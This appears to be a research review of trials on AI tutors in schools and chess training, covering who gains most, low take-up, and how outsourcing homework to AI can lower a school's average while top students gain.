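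The trial is much better evidence that the assistant didn't help. About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, compared with 11 percent for practice or test preparation and under 1 percent for feedback on their own work. The Maryland assistant only responded to questions, whereas the software in the Medly and Taipei trials set problems that students had to attempt. *Interact More, Learn More?*, a trial of a similar tutor based on course materials in an introductory marketing course, also found no significant difference in academic performance.

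Another study by Liu, who led the Maryland trial, suggests that students use a tutor more when teachers assign the work. According to Barshay, teachers in Arizona assigned middle school students problems on Goblins, an AI maths tutor, and half of the 6,000 students solved at least two a week. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who did less. They may simply have been more motivated, since students were not randomly assigned to Goblins.

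### How much of the research can show cause and effect

*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, published by Education Week in November 2026, reported that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers had found only 52 that could test cause and effect. It also reported that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The Maryland and Tennessee results show that an AI tutor can add little when students rarely use it.

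In August, the SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* concluded that AI-led tutoring software could be useful for extra practice but isn't yet as well supported by evidence as intensive human tutoring. It also found that results depend as much on how teachers or parents fit the software into a student's work as on the software itself.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Maryland's assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was more than two years old when the results came out. Harrison and colleagues suggest repeating small randomised trials like theirs as the tools change and combining the results, so that schools don't have to rely on a single study of a version they can no longer buy.

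## Which students gain most from the same AI tutor

An AI tutor that raises a class's average may help every student a little, or help some a lot and others hardly at all. In a trial in Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Some other trials have found the largest gains among weak students, and others among students who are skilled at using AI, whatever their grades. Most of these other trials are small.

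### The trial in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 12 government-supported schools. Google ran it with Fab AI, which works on technology for the children who are learning least. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the 48 grade 7 and 8 maths classes to use Guided Learning, a tutor built into Google's Gemini chatbot. The other classes kept their usual lessons.

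Google asked teachers to use Guided Learning in two of the four weekly maths periods for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. The teacher introduced the topic, and pupils then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, starting from a prompt the teacher had written. One pupil typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles each lesson. After the pair work, the class discussed what it had learned.

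The classes used Guided Learning for an average of about 15 hours, more than Google had asked for. Weaker pupils often don't use voluntary tools, but these sessions were part of the lesson, so low use probably doesn't explain why weaker pupils gained less. Pupils also rarely used the tutor to get answers. Another Google model classified about 5 percent of the chats as mainly seeking solutions.

Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, wrote the maths tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. At the end, pupils in the Guided Learning classes were 0.258 SD ahead, with a plausible range of 0.027 to 0.488 SD. The range is wide because the researchers randomised only 48 classes. The Guided Learning classes had started about 0.17 SD behind, and the estimate varies from 0.22 to 0.32 SD depending on how the researchers adjust for this.

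Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is this large because it is based on the assumption that pupils in poorer countries usually progress by only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year. It doesn't mean that pupils covered more than a year of the syllabus in eight weeks.

### How much more the stronger pupils gained

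Pupils with higher maths scores before the trial gained more from Guided Learning, by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each additional SD in their earlier score. The estimated gain for an average pupil was 0.25 SD, so a pupil who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The estimated gain reaches zero for pupils about 1.3 SD below average, and fewer than one in ten started lower than that.

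The 0.195 estimate has a 95 percent interval from 0.074 to 0.315. The table keeps the average gain at 0.25 SD and varies only how much the gain depends on prior achievement.

| Maths score before the trial | Best estimate (0.195) | Low end (0.074) | High end (0.315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD above average | +0.45 | +0.32 | +0.57 |
| Average | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 SD below average | +0.06 | +0.18 | −0.07 |
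| 1.3 SD below average | 0 | +0.15 | −0.16 |

Stronger pupils gain more in every column, but the weakest may have gained a useful amount or lost ground. The uncertainty about the average gain matters even more. If the average gain was 0.03 SD, more than two in five pupils gained nothing or lost ground, whereas almost everyone gained if it was 0.49 SD.

These figures also assume that the gain rises by the same amount for each extra SD of prior achievement. But all pupils below average might, for example, have gained about 0.1 SD, with the gain rising steeply only for pupils above average. Google doesn't report separate results for the top, middle and bottom thirds, so the figures for the weakest pupils depend heavily on this assumption.

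The effect of Guided Learning also differed by grade, raising scores by about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and lowering them by about 0.08 SD in grade 7. Both grades took the same test, so grade 8 pupils probably had higher scores to begin with. A tutor that worked only in grade 8 would then seem to favour high scorers, even if it helped everyone in grade 8 equally. If grade 8 pupils started half an SD ahead, the grade difference would account for about a third of the 0.195. Google doesn't report a separate figure for each grade, so it's unclear how much of the 0.195 comes from differences between classmates.

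Guided Learning left a wider gap between stronger and weaker pupils than ordinary lessons did. Among pupils in the same school and grade, one who started 1 SD ahead of another finished about 0.38 SD ahead with Guided Learning, compared with about 0.19 SD with ordinary lessons. Both gaps are much smaller than the initial one, partly because luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the next.

Google acknowledges the result and notes that new educational technology often widens gaps, though it aims to narrow them. It suspects that low motivation and poor digital and reading skills hold weaker pupils back, and it plans further trials in other countries.

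### Undergraduates with an ordinary chatbot

Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern among undergraduates. The July 2026 version of their paper reports an average gain of 0.27 SD and suggests that AI may widen achievement gaps. Their March draft had reported a gain of 0.25 SD, mostly among middle performers, and suggested that AI might reduce those gaps.

The two conclusions come from sorting students differently. The "middle performers" were students with middling scores on the final test. In the July version, AI made students about 8 percentage points more likely to get at least two of the five questions right, and almost 10 points more likely to get at least three. It hardly changed how many got four or five. These results show where in the range of final scores the gain appeared, but not which students had been strong beforehand.

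For the July version, the researchers also sorted students by college grades and by scores on the SAT, the US college entrance test. The bottom quarter gained only about 0.05 SD by either measure. The other three quarters gained between 0.19 and 0.29 SD when sorted by grades. When sorted by SAT score, the second-highest quarter gained the most, at 0.40 SD.

Each quarter had only about 50 students, and only half of them had AI, so these differences could be due to chance. Another subgroup result changed between versions. In the March version, frequent AI users gained 0.50 SD and infrequent users had no significant gain, but in the July version, experience with AI made no consistent difference. The bottom quarter was also not weak by most standards, since the average SAT score in the experiment was 1386 out of 1600.

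### Physics students in China

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, ran two five-week experiments at a high school in southwest China. The weakest students gained in one and the strongest in the other.

In the first experiment, students reported which physics homework problems they had got wrong. Some got those problems back two days later and again after a week, with AI-written hints in one booklet and the workbook's answers in another. The researchers told them to try each problem alone, then read the hint, then look at the answer. Others got the problems and answers without hints, and a control group got nothing back. Everything was on paper because the school doesn't allow devices in class.

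Students in the bottom third on the previous term's exam scored 0.67 SD higher than the control group with AI hints and 0.74 SD higher with only the workbook's answers, so most of their gain probably came from trying the missed problems again. The hints may have mattered more for the middle third, who gained 0.10 SD with hints but lost 0.54 SD with answers alone. The top third gained little either way.

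In the second experiment, students could ask for help with any problem or topic. Some had to choose the kind of help, such as a hint, an explanation or more practice problems, while the system chose for others. The top third gained 0.38 SD when they chose for themselves, while the bottom third scored 0.20 SD lower than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. When the system chose, the top third gained 0.31 SD and the bottom third stayed level, but neither result was statistically significant.

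These groups were very small. In the first experiment, the bottom third included 13 students with AI hints and 10 without any help. Across the two experiments, the researchers estimated 12 effects on exam scores for particular thirds of the class, and three were statistically significant. Even if no kind of help had any effect, there would be about an even chance of at least one significant result. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the students from the analysis because they hadn't completed all the tests and questionnaires.

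### Skill at using AI

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* found that stronger students tend to use AI more actively. This may be why they gain more. In the trial, 318 university students took a short course on either Python or game theory. About two-thirds could use a GPT assistant while studying and doing an assignment. Everyone then took an exam without it.

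The researchers read the chats and sorted the AI users by what they mostly did. About half of the game theory students and 61 percent of the Python students either ignored the assistant or copied its answers with little thought. These students scored about the same as students without AI. The rest, who tried problems before asking, questioned the replies or corrected mistakes, scored higher.

This difference in behaviour accounted for 19 percent of the link between prior knowledge and exam score in game theory and 32 percent in Python. For university ranking, the shares were 14 and 31 percent. Most of the stronger students' advantage therefore has other explanations. Some of it would exist without AI, because students who know more usually do better in exams.

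The trial directly tested who gains more from AI, but the results were inconclusive. Students with more prior knowledge and those from higher-ranked universities gained more in both courses, but the differences were close to zero in game theory and none was statistically significant.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that prior achievement mattered less than skill with AI. They asked 179 Texas A&M University students, most of them engineers, to study how large language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except AI. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent and the other group 48 percent.

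Students with high grades or high scores on an earlier test gained no more from AI than students with low ones. Students who were better at writing prompts and checking replies gained more. Beginners gained the most if they had this skill, and much less if they didn't.

The result depends on how well Anand and Idan measured the skill, and they describe the measurement in two incompatible ways. They list the skill among the things students rated themselves on before the experiment, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to rate it. The group without AI also lost 20 students before the final exam, compared with 9 in the AI group. A trial this small could easily miss a real difference between students with high and low grades.

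### When the gap opens and closes

How long a trial lasts may also affect whether the gap seems to widen. Lee (2026), in *Who Benefits, and When?*, followed 23 third-graders in one class for a semester as they used a maths platform that matched problems to each child's level. After a month, scores near the top of the class had risen by about 13 points out of 100, while scores in the middle and near the bottom hadn't clearly changed. By the end of the semester, all three had risen by about 20 points.

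If Lee's study had ended after one month, its results would have suggested that the platform favoured strong pupils. But the study had no comparison class, so the children might have improved as much with ordinary lessons. The gap between the upper and lower quartiles also swung widely, from 25 points at the start to 50 after one month, 8 after two months and 29 at the end. Such swings are easy to get with 23 children and four different tests. The study is therefore a reason to run longer trials, but it's weak evidence that lower-scoring pupils catch up.

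| Study | Learners | Tool | Who gained most | Did the gap widen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8, Sierra Leone | Guided tutor, used in pairs in lessons | Pupils with higher maths scores | Yes |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 US undergraduates | Ordinary ChatGPT | Students above the bottom quarter | Probably, but the groups are small |
| Dai and colleagues, first experiment | 121 high school students, China | Missed problems returned with AI hints | Bottom third | It narrowed, but also without AI |
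| Dai and colleagues, second experiment | 266 students at the same school | AI help on request | Top third | Yes, when students chose the kind of help |
| *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* | 318 university students | GPT assistant | Stronger students, possibly | Unclear |
| Anand and Idan | 179 Texas students | Free ChatGPT | Students skilled at using AI | Not between high and low grades |
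| Lee | 23 third-graders | Adaptive maths platform | Stronger pupils at first, then all about equally | Only at first, and with no comparison class |

The Sierra Leone trial is the only one here with more than a few hundred students, so its result deserves the most weight. Two of the smaller trials had results in the same direction, at least for some students. The best result for weak students was in the first physics experiment, where the exercise worked about as well without AI.

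### Knowing enough to ask and to check

A tutor that asks questions only works if the student can answer some of them. When a guided tutor asks Maya what each gym costs after two months, she has to see that the first one costs $30 plus two payments of $15. If she can't, she may not know what to ask the tutor either.

About three-quarters of Gemini's messages to pupils in Sierra Leone contained guiding questions. Teachers wrote the opening prompts, but pupils had to manage the rest of the conversation themselves. That may be one reason stronger pupils gained more, but Google can't check this because pairs of pupils shared devices, so the researchers couldn't match the chats to individual test scores.

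Anand and Idan tested a way to make asking easier by giving some beginners a list of the main topics and a suggested order for studying them. These students averaged 45 percent on the final exam, compared with 38 percent for beginners who had ChatGPT alone. The list seemed to help most with students who were bad at using AI. Both results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Making beginners study for an extra hour a day without the list didn't help.

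Checking the AI's answers also takes knowledge. In the game theory course, 24 of the 158 AI users mostly caught and corrected the assistant's mistakes. None did in the Python course, because the assistant made hardly any mistakes there. If catching mistakes were the main advantage of knowing more, stronger students should have gained more from AI in game theory than in Python. The estimated difference is in the opposite direction, though it is too uncertain to rule anything out. With today's more accurate models, knowing what to ask is likely to matter more than being able to check the answers.

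### Reading

Google tested pupils' English reading before the Sierra Leone trial. Pupils with better reading scores gained no more from Guided Learning than pupils with worse ones, even though a chatbot tutor teaches mainly through text. The largest effect consistent with the data is less than 0.1 SD of additional gain for each extra SD of reading, about half the effect of an extra SD of maths.

The lesson format may have hidden the problem, because pupils who struggled to read the screen had a partner beside them and a teacher walking round the room. Google still lists reading among the likely barriers, and teachers in its focus groups said gaps in basic literacy made the sessions harder. None of these trials tested children using a tutor alone at home, where they would have less help reading its messages.

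### Managing one's own study

Weaker students may also be worse at managing their own study. This could explain why the bottom third in the physics experiments gained when they got their missed problems back with instructions, but not when they had to ask for help. They also asked for less help, making about four requests each, compared with six in the top third and nine in the middle.

In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more even though teachers chose the topics, scheduled the sessions and kept pupils on task. Differences in how well pupils manage their own study therefore can't be the whole explanation there.

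Instructions that help weak students may have drawbacks for strong ones. In the first physics experiment, the top third rated their study habits lower at the end than similar students in the control group did, by 0.48 SD with the AI hints and 0.97 SD with only the workbook's answers. Their exam scores didn't fall. In the second experiment, the bottom third, not the top, reported managing their learning less well, and only when they had to choose the type of help. These results come from questionnaires answered by groups of a few dozen students at most, so they may not reflect what students actually did.

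### Learning more from the same practice

Strong students may learn more from an hour of practice. A pupil who is already fluent with fractions can spend a lesson on equations learning about equations, while a classmate who isn't fluent has to work on both at once. This would explain why stronger pupils gained more from guided practice in Sierra Leone, and it would fit the larger losses among high achievers in the Chinese county.

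The first physics experiment seems to contradict this, because weak students gained more from retrying the problems they had missed. But strong students had fewer mistakes to correct, about 7 each compared with 10 in the bottom third. They may also have learned less from redoing problems they had nearly got right, and harder problems might have helped them more. One high achiever in Lee's study finished the textbook work in about five minutes and sometimes waited 20 minutes for the rest of the class. The platform gave this child harder problems to do while waiting.

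Matching problems to each student's level could therefore help both groups. A lower-achieving girl in the same class solved first-grade problems after failing at third-grade ones, and said she could later solve the third-grade ones too. But children who couldn't log in or navigate the platform got little from it, however well the problems matched their level.

### Ceilings and floors in tests

A short or easy test can also hide gains among the strongest students, because a student who already gets everything right can't score any higher. This is called a ceiling effect. The test in Contractor and Reyes's first session had only five questions, so a student who would have got all five right without AI had no room to improve. This may partly explain why the gains showed up among middling scores.

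A test has a floor effect when it is so hard that weak pupils can learn a good deal and still get almost everything wrong. In Sierra Leone, half of the test covered what the classes had just been studying, and the rest covered broader material, including basics from earlier grades. Those easier questions should have let weak pupils show some progress.

Oxford MeasurEd also adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each question, so that results before and after the trial were on the same scale. The adjustment can't show gains that no question was easy enough to detect. Google doesn't report how many pupils scored near zero. If many did, the weakest pupils may have gained more than 0.06 SD, and the gap may have widened by less than estimated.

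## Who studies with AI when nobody requires it

Pupils in Sierra Leone used an AI tutor for about 15 hours because it was part of their maths lessons. A student at home can stop using the same tutor after a minute or never open it.

### How take-up changes the average

If a tool has no effect on students who don't use it, its effect on a group is its average effect on users multiplied by the share who use it. A tutor that raises users' scores by 0.30 SD then raises the group's average by only 0.03 SD if one student in ten uses it. But a tool can also affect students who don't use it. If the Maryland assistant really lowered grades, it must have done so mostly among students who never opened it.

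When a trial runs during lessons, nearly all students use the tool, and staff are in the room to keep them using it, as in Turkey. Such a trial therefore overstates what a school would gain by only giving students logins.

Even compulsory sessions don't guarantee that students use the AI. In the Tennessee trial, students assigned to Khan Academy practised on it about 30 minutes more per week than the control group. According to Oreopoulos and Low, 96 percent of them messaged the AI tutor, Khanmigo, at least once, but the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but students messaged the tutor no more than before.

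Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student can already use the technology as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way". Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, has called the tutor a "non-event" for most students.

Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a student who took part for the whole second year gained 0.14 SD, compared with about 0.08 SD for everyone assigned to the program, some of whom had left the remedial sessions. Khan Academy emphasises the 0.14 figure in its account of the trial. That figure is the better guide for a student who will keep practising, but a district deciding whether to buy the program should expect a gain closer to 0.08 SD.

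### The five-percent problem

Schools had trouble getting students to use learning software long before chatbots. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), Laurence Holt reviewed studies of four maths practice programs that many US schools use. Each study reported a gain for students who used the program as recommended: 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL.

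Khan Academy recommended at least 30 minutes a week. In its study of 99 school districts, 4.7 percent of students did so. If the other students gained nothing, the average gain was about 0.01 SD, too small to show up in a district's results. Holt writes that use of the other programs was similarly low, but gives an exact figure only for Khan Academy.

The other 95 percent probably gained something, because 30 minutes is a recommendation and students who did 20 minutes still practised. The 0.26 SD estimate could be too high, since students chose how much to practise. Hilary Yamtich, a teacher in Oakland who ran her own study, told Holt that more motivated students are more likely to choose to use Khan Academy. Those students might have gained as much from a paper workbook.

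The evidence is mixed on who the regular users were. A 2022 Washington, DC, study of Zearn, another maths program, found that the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas, and less likely to be at risk of falling behind. The Khan Academy study found no particular pattern. Another Zearn study found that heavy users were more likely to believe they could improve at maths, but practice may have given them that belief.

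Even if all of Khan Academy's regular users came from the top third of students, they would make up about 14 percent of that third, and a gain of 0.26 SD each would raise its average by less than 0.04 SD. A program with so few users can help them a lot without noticeably widening the gap between strong and weak groups.

The Harvard researchers who studied DreamBox found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on what students preferred, so low use doesn't necessarily mean low motivation. Korbey (2025) reports that many US teachers have little time for practice of any kind, because they must cover more than two dozen standards a year and schools now put more emphasis on concepts.

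The programs can also discourage weaker students. Stacy Marple, a researcher at the education organisation WestEd, saw a seventh-grader click each answer in turn because the student didn't understand an instruction to "isolate the variable". In another classroom, few students watched the explanatory videos because the program counted a video as a hint and took points off.

The education writer Stephen Downes accepts the main point but asks what schools should do about it. He thinks neither enforcing proper use nor returning all maths teaching to people is practical, and he asks how many teachers teach "as intended". Studies of textbooks and lesson plans could have the same problem if they counted only the classes that followed the materials closely.

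### Goblins in Arizona

An AI tutor might get more students to practise if it is easier to talk to. Goblins, a tutor that Arizona's Deer Valley district introduced to its middle schools in 2025–26, gives step-by-step help by text, on a virtual whiteboard or aloud, through a cartoon version of the student's own teacher. It speaks English, Spanish and six other languages.

According to Barshay, half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, but only 6 percent used Goblins for half an hour a week. That share is close to Khan Academy's 4.7 percent. Whether Goblins solved the five-percent problem therefore depends on how much practice counts as enough.

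If Goblins caused the whole 0.11 SD lead of the students who solved two problems a week, it raised the average across all 6,000 students by roughly 0.05 SD. But the students in the lead may have been more motivated or had better organised teachers. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomised trial to find out how much of the lead Goblins caused.

Teachers' choices affected the use of Goblins as much as students' choices did. The district encouraged teachers to use it with struggling students, but some assigned it to whole classes and others didn't use it. Goblins appeared to reach some English learners and students with disabilities, groups that practice software often fails to engage. Jing Liu, who led the study, credits the voice feature, but the study didn't compare Goblins with and without it.

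### Adding a human tutor

Another way to raise take-up is to have a person check that students are practising. Most research on this pairs human tutors with older software that chooses and marks problems, rather than with chatbots. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, summarise a year-long study that compared students who had both the software and an online human tutor with matched students who had only the software.

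Weaker students used the software less than stronger ones. Students who started one standard deviation (SD) below average scored 0.15 SD higher on state tests with a human tutor than without one. The benefit was smaller for students with higher earlier scores, and the average gain was not significant. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023), a study of 585 students at three low-income schools, also suggests that lower achievers may benefit more.

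Matching can't rule out that students with a human tutor differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Gurung and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Ready and colleagues, in which online tutors plus software raised scores by only 0.05 SD. Students who got the recommended amount gained 0.26 SD, but they weren't a random group.

Gurung and colleagues tested whether tutors could save time by going first to the students who needed them most. At one US middle school, 635 students practised maths on IXL without human help in autumn. In spring, university students joined them on Zoom as tutors twice a week. The tutors checked in on students with below-median test scores for about 7.5 minutes each per session, while the rest had to ask for help.

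Students near the median spent 25 percent more time practising in spring than in autumn, and their growth on a standardised test was 61 percent higher. Weaker students seemed to gain more from having a tutor come to them, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Every student had access to some human help in spring, so other changes between the two terms could explain part of the improvement.

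Randomised trials in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) had a less encouraging result. Pupils in grades 1 to 5 were meant to use an AI reading tutor for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some worked alone, and others worked in small groups with a person who kept them engaged but didn't teach reading. This person was an after-school staff member in one district and a middle school student in the other.

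| | District A (174 pupils, after school) | District B (181 pupils, in school) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils working alone who ever used the AI tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Average use by pupils working alone | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Extra use with a human tutor | 1.0 minutes a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
| Difference in reading scores with a human tutor | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

Neither difference in reading scores was statistically significant. The human tutors increased pupils' use of the AI tutor by only about 22 minutes in District A and 98 minutes in District B over the whole program, too little to teach much reading. Among the pupils who worked alone, those who used the AI tutor tended to be higher achievers, even though schools had set aside time for everyone to use it.

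Human tutors may help weaker students more when they teach as well as encourage, as they did in the maths studies. But Robinson and colleagues tested cause and effect more rigorously, so the 0.15 SD gain needs to be confirmed in a randomised trial before schools rely on it.

### What chess shows about the strongest learners

The Tennessee trial included only students who were behind in maths, and most trials with separate results for high achievers included at most a few dozen of them. Chess offers evidence about much stronger learners. Players have trained with computers for almost fifty years, mostly by choice, and compete without them. Their Elo ratings rise when they win and fall when they lose, and range from about 800 for a novice to nearly 2,900 for a world champion. The scale has no maximum score, so it can register gains even among the best players.

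The first chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) compared changes in the ratings of about 20,000 tournament players in the two regions. Western players moved ahead after 1977, and the gap closed after 1989.

Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points on average, which made a player rated 2,000 about 3 percent more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. The researchers knew only whether computers were on sale in a player's region, so the 11-point average includes players who didn't own one. Those who trained with a computer probably gained more.

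Only players who were weaker than the best computer available at the time benefited. Early computers played at an amateur level, so the strongest players had little to learn from them. Among players active throughout the 1980s, ratings grew further apart in both regions, but less in the West, where computers helped weaker players keep up. These players were weak only by tournament standards, since almost everyone in the data had a rating above 1,800.

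Today's strongest players no longer face that limit. Stockfish, a free chess program, is rated 3,641, while Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player in history, peaked at 2,882. The data end in 2000, so they can't show how much elite players gain from a program that strong.

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI*, studied who asks for such help. On the website Lichess, any player can have Stockfish review a finished game for free and show the best move in each position. The study followed 52,251 people through up to 50 games each against computer opponents. Players requested reviews of 15 percent of the games, and 71 percent of players never requested one.

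Players were more likely to ask for a review after a win (21 percent) than after a loss (11 percent), although losses contain more to learn from. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to review their losses. Players who reviewed losses went on to play more accurately, while those who reviewed wins played slightly worse. Ten reviewed losses were associated with a rise of only about 0.5 points on a 100-point accuracy scale.

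Motivated players may review more losses and also improve faster for other reasons. To separate the effect of reviewing from that of motivation, Riedl and Bogert used influences on reviewing that shouldn't depend on a player's effort, such as how many games other people had reviewed that day. After this adjustment, they found that reviews had no effect on accuracy. An earlier version of the paper, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, had treated the improvement after reviewed losses as learning.

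The adjustment is open to doubt because it also relies on whether a player had ever used the review feature, which is partly the player's own choice. The conclusion that AI widens the skill gap is even weaker, because it rests on stronger players improving more per review, a comparison that doesn't adjust for motivation. If reviews have no effect, they can't widen the gap.

### Motivation and skill in a chess trial

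A randomised trial gives better evidence on whether strong learners use AI well when left to themselves. Stefanos Poulidis, of the business school INSEAD, ran it with two researchers from the Turkish trial. They recruited 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. All had trained for at least a year.

In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis describes a study in which all the players practised at home for 12 weeks against a computer matched to their level. The program alerted them when a position had an especially good move, then showed them whether they had found it. Half the players could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

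Players with a button for AI help improved by 30 percent, while players without it improved by 64 percent. Those with the button did better during practice games but worse when tested without help. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that the harm came from asking for help with positions that were hard but within the player's reach. Asking about very easy or very hard positions made little difference.

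Players with the button asked for about five moves a game in the first week and 11 by the last. They also played 24 percent fewer practice games. Many knew they were relying on it too much and said it made training less rewarding.

Having the button hurt players less if they had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but it still hurt them. Motivation helped somewhat, though the researchers didn't assign it at random. The button hurt stronger players about as much as it hurt beginners. This suggests that skill alone doesn't protect high achievers, which fits the large losses among the top third in the Chinese county. Every player had some AI help, so the trial can't show whether the alerts were better than training without AI.

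The Lichess reviews came after players had made every decision, whereas the button let players skip decisions, which may be why it did so much harm. Asking a chatbot to check a finished essay is similar to using the Lichess reviews, while asking it for the next paragraph is closer to using the button.

### Why chess may not carry over to school

Chess players have a strong reason to train without relying on AI. No More Marking's *Three things chess can teach us about education* points out that they are all preparing for a match in which they can't use technology. Students can gain marks by copying homework answers, a reward chess players don't get for copying moves in practice. The article argues that exams without technology would give students a similar reason to study. But many students who had such exams still outsourced their homework, including most AI users in the Chinese county.

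People who join a chess club or play in tournaments have chosen the game, but most students haven't chosen algebra. Students' interest therefore varies more, and a tool that suits keen chess players could leave many of them behind. Weaker students may fall further behind in school than weaker players do in chess.

Chess computers and AI tutors also give different kinds of help. Stockfish can evaluate any chess position more accurately than any person, but a history essay has no single best next sentence. Chess programs traditionally show what to play without explaining why, while a chatbot can explain an idea several ways. Early chess computers helped most where players had few people to train with. Gaessler and Piezunka found a smaller benefit in countries with more chess events, so a student with a good teacher may gain less from an AI tutor than a student without one.

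### Students who teach themselves

Some students use AI to study without being asked. Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive* describes Nash Goldstein, a 16-year-old who taught himself statistics in 2024 with GPT-4o and Claude. He set up one version of ChatGPT to ask questions before giving answers and used it for topics he found hard, but used the ordinary version for topics he was good at because it was faster. He ranked both chatbots above a normal classroom for efficiency, but preferred to learn at school with his classmates.

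Goldstein thought the method worked for him because he usually half-understood a topic already, and that it would work badly for students who knew little. Sean Geraghty, a former maths teacher who had hired him as an intern, guessed from experience, without measurements, that AI would be worse than a typical human tutor for 80 percent of students, equally good for 15 percent and better for 5 percent.

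One student's account can show how a keen learner uses AI, but not how much more the student learns because of it. Goldstein took no test comparing what he learned with what he would have learned from a textbook, and Geraghty expected him to get the same top exam score after a year of ordinary lessons. Selective schools raise the same problem, because their results may be high due to the pupils they admit. Only a comparison with equally strong pupils taught elsewhere could show what the AI contributed.

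## How the average can fall while the top rises

Some students at a school use AI to understand statistics, as Goldstein did, and others paste their homework into it. The school's average depends on how many students do each and how much they gain or lose.

### The sum for one group

Suppose everyone in a group uses AI. A share s of them outsource their work, and each ends up L standard deviations (SD) below where they would have been without AI. The rest use it to study, and each ends up g above. The group's average then changes by:

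(1 − s)g − sL

If half the group outsources, and each outsourcer loses L = 0.40 SD while each studying student gains g = 0.20 SD, the group's average changes by 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.40, a fall of 0.10 SD. With a share s outsourcing, gains and losses cancel out when (1 − s)g = sL, so the break-even share is s = g/(g + L). Here that is 0.20/0.60, or one third. Whenever an outsourcer loses twice as much as a studying student gains, the average falls if more than a third of the group outsources.

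If some of the group don't use AI, the change shrinks in proportion, but the break-even share among users stays the same.

### A school in thirds

The next example splits a school into thirds by marks before AI. Students who outsource their work lose 0.40 SD, whichever third they are in. That is about twice the loss in the Turkish trial and half the maths loss in the Chinese county. The gain from studying rises with prior achievement, roughly as it did in Sierra Leone. The share of students who outsource in each third is invented, and no study has measured these shares by third.

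| Third | Share outsourcing (s) | Gain from studying (g) | Break-even share | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 80% | 0.05 | 11% | −0.31 SD |
| Middle | 60% | 0.20 | 33% | −0.16 SD |
| Top | 20% | 0.40 | 50% | +0.24 SD |
| Whole school | 53% | | | −0.08 SD |

The school's average falls by 0.08 SD while the top third gains 0.24. The average would fall even if nobody in the top third outsourced, because the other two thirds lose more in total than the top third could gain.

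The next table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Bottom | Middle | Top | Whole school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong students outsource less (as above) | −0.31 | −0.16 | +0.24 | −0.08 |
| 80% outsource in every third | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| 80% everywhere, and top outsourcers lose 0.60 | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.40 | −0.33 |
| 20% outsource in every third | −0.04 | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.09 |
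| Strong students outsource less, but nobody gains from studying with AI | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.08 | −0.21 |

The second row uses the share found among established AI users in the Chinese county, where outsourcers and other users had similar earlier marks. All three thirds lose, although the gap between top and bottom still grows slightly. In the third row the top loses most and the gap shrinks, as it did in the county. The figure of 0.60 is based on the county's results, where the top third lost one and a half times as much as the bottom third. Outsourcers in the top third would also have lost one and a half times as much as those in the bottom third if both thirds outsourced equally and gained nothing from studying with AI.

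The claim therefore depends chiefly on whether strong students outsource less. If the share of the top third who outsource rises from 20 to 80 percent, the group's gain of 0.24 SD becomes a loss of 0.24 SD. If the share stays at 20 percent but each outsourcer loses 0.60 SD instead of 0.40, the group still gains 0.20 SD. A better tutor couldn't prevent a loss when 80 percent outsource, because the other students would each have to gain 1.6 SD to offset the outsourcers' losses. Even the Harvard physics students, tested right after one lesson, gained at most 1.3 SD.

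If strong and weak students outsourced at the same rate, the average could still fall while the top rose, but only within a narrow range of rates. With the gains in the first table, the school's average falls once more than 35 percent of students outsource, and the top third's average falls once more than 50 percent do. The county's rate of 81 percent is well above that range.

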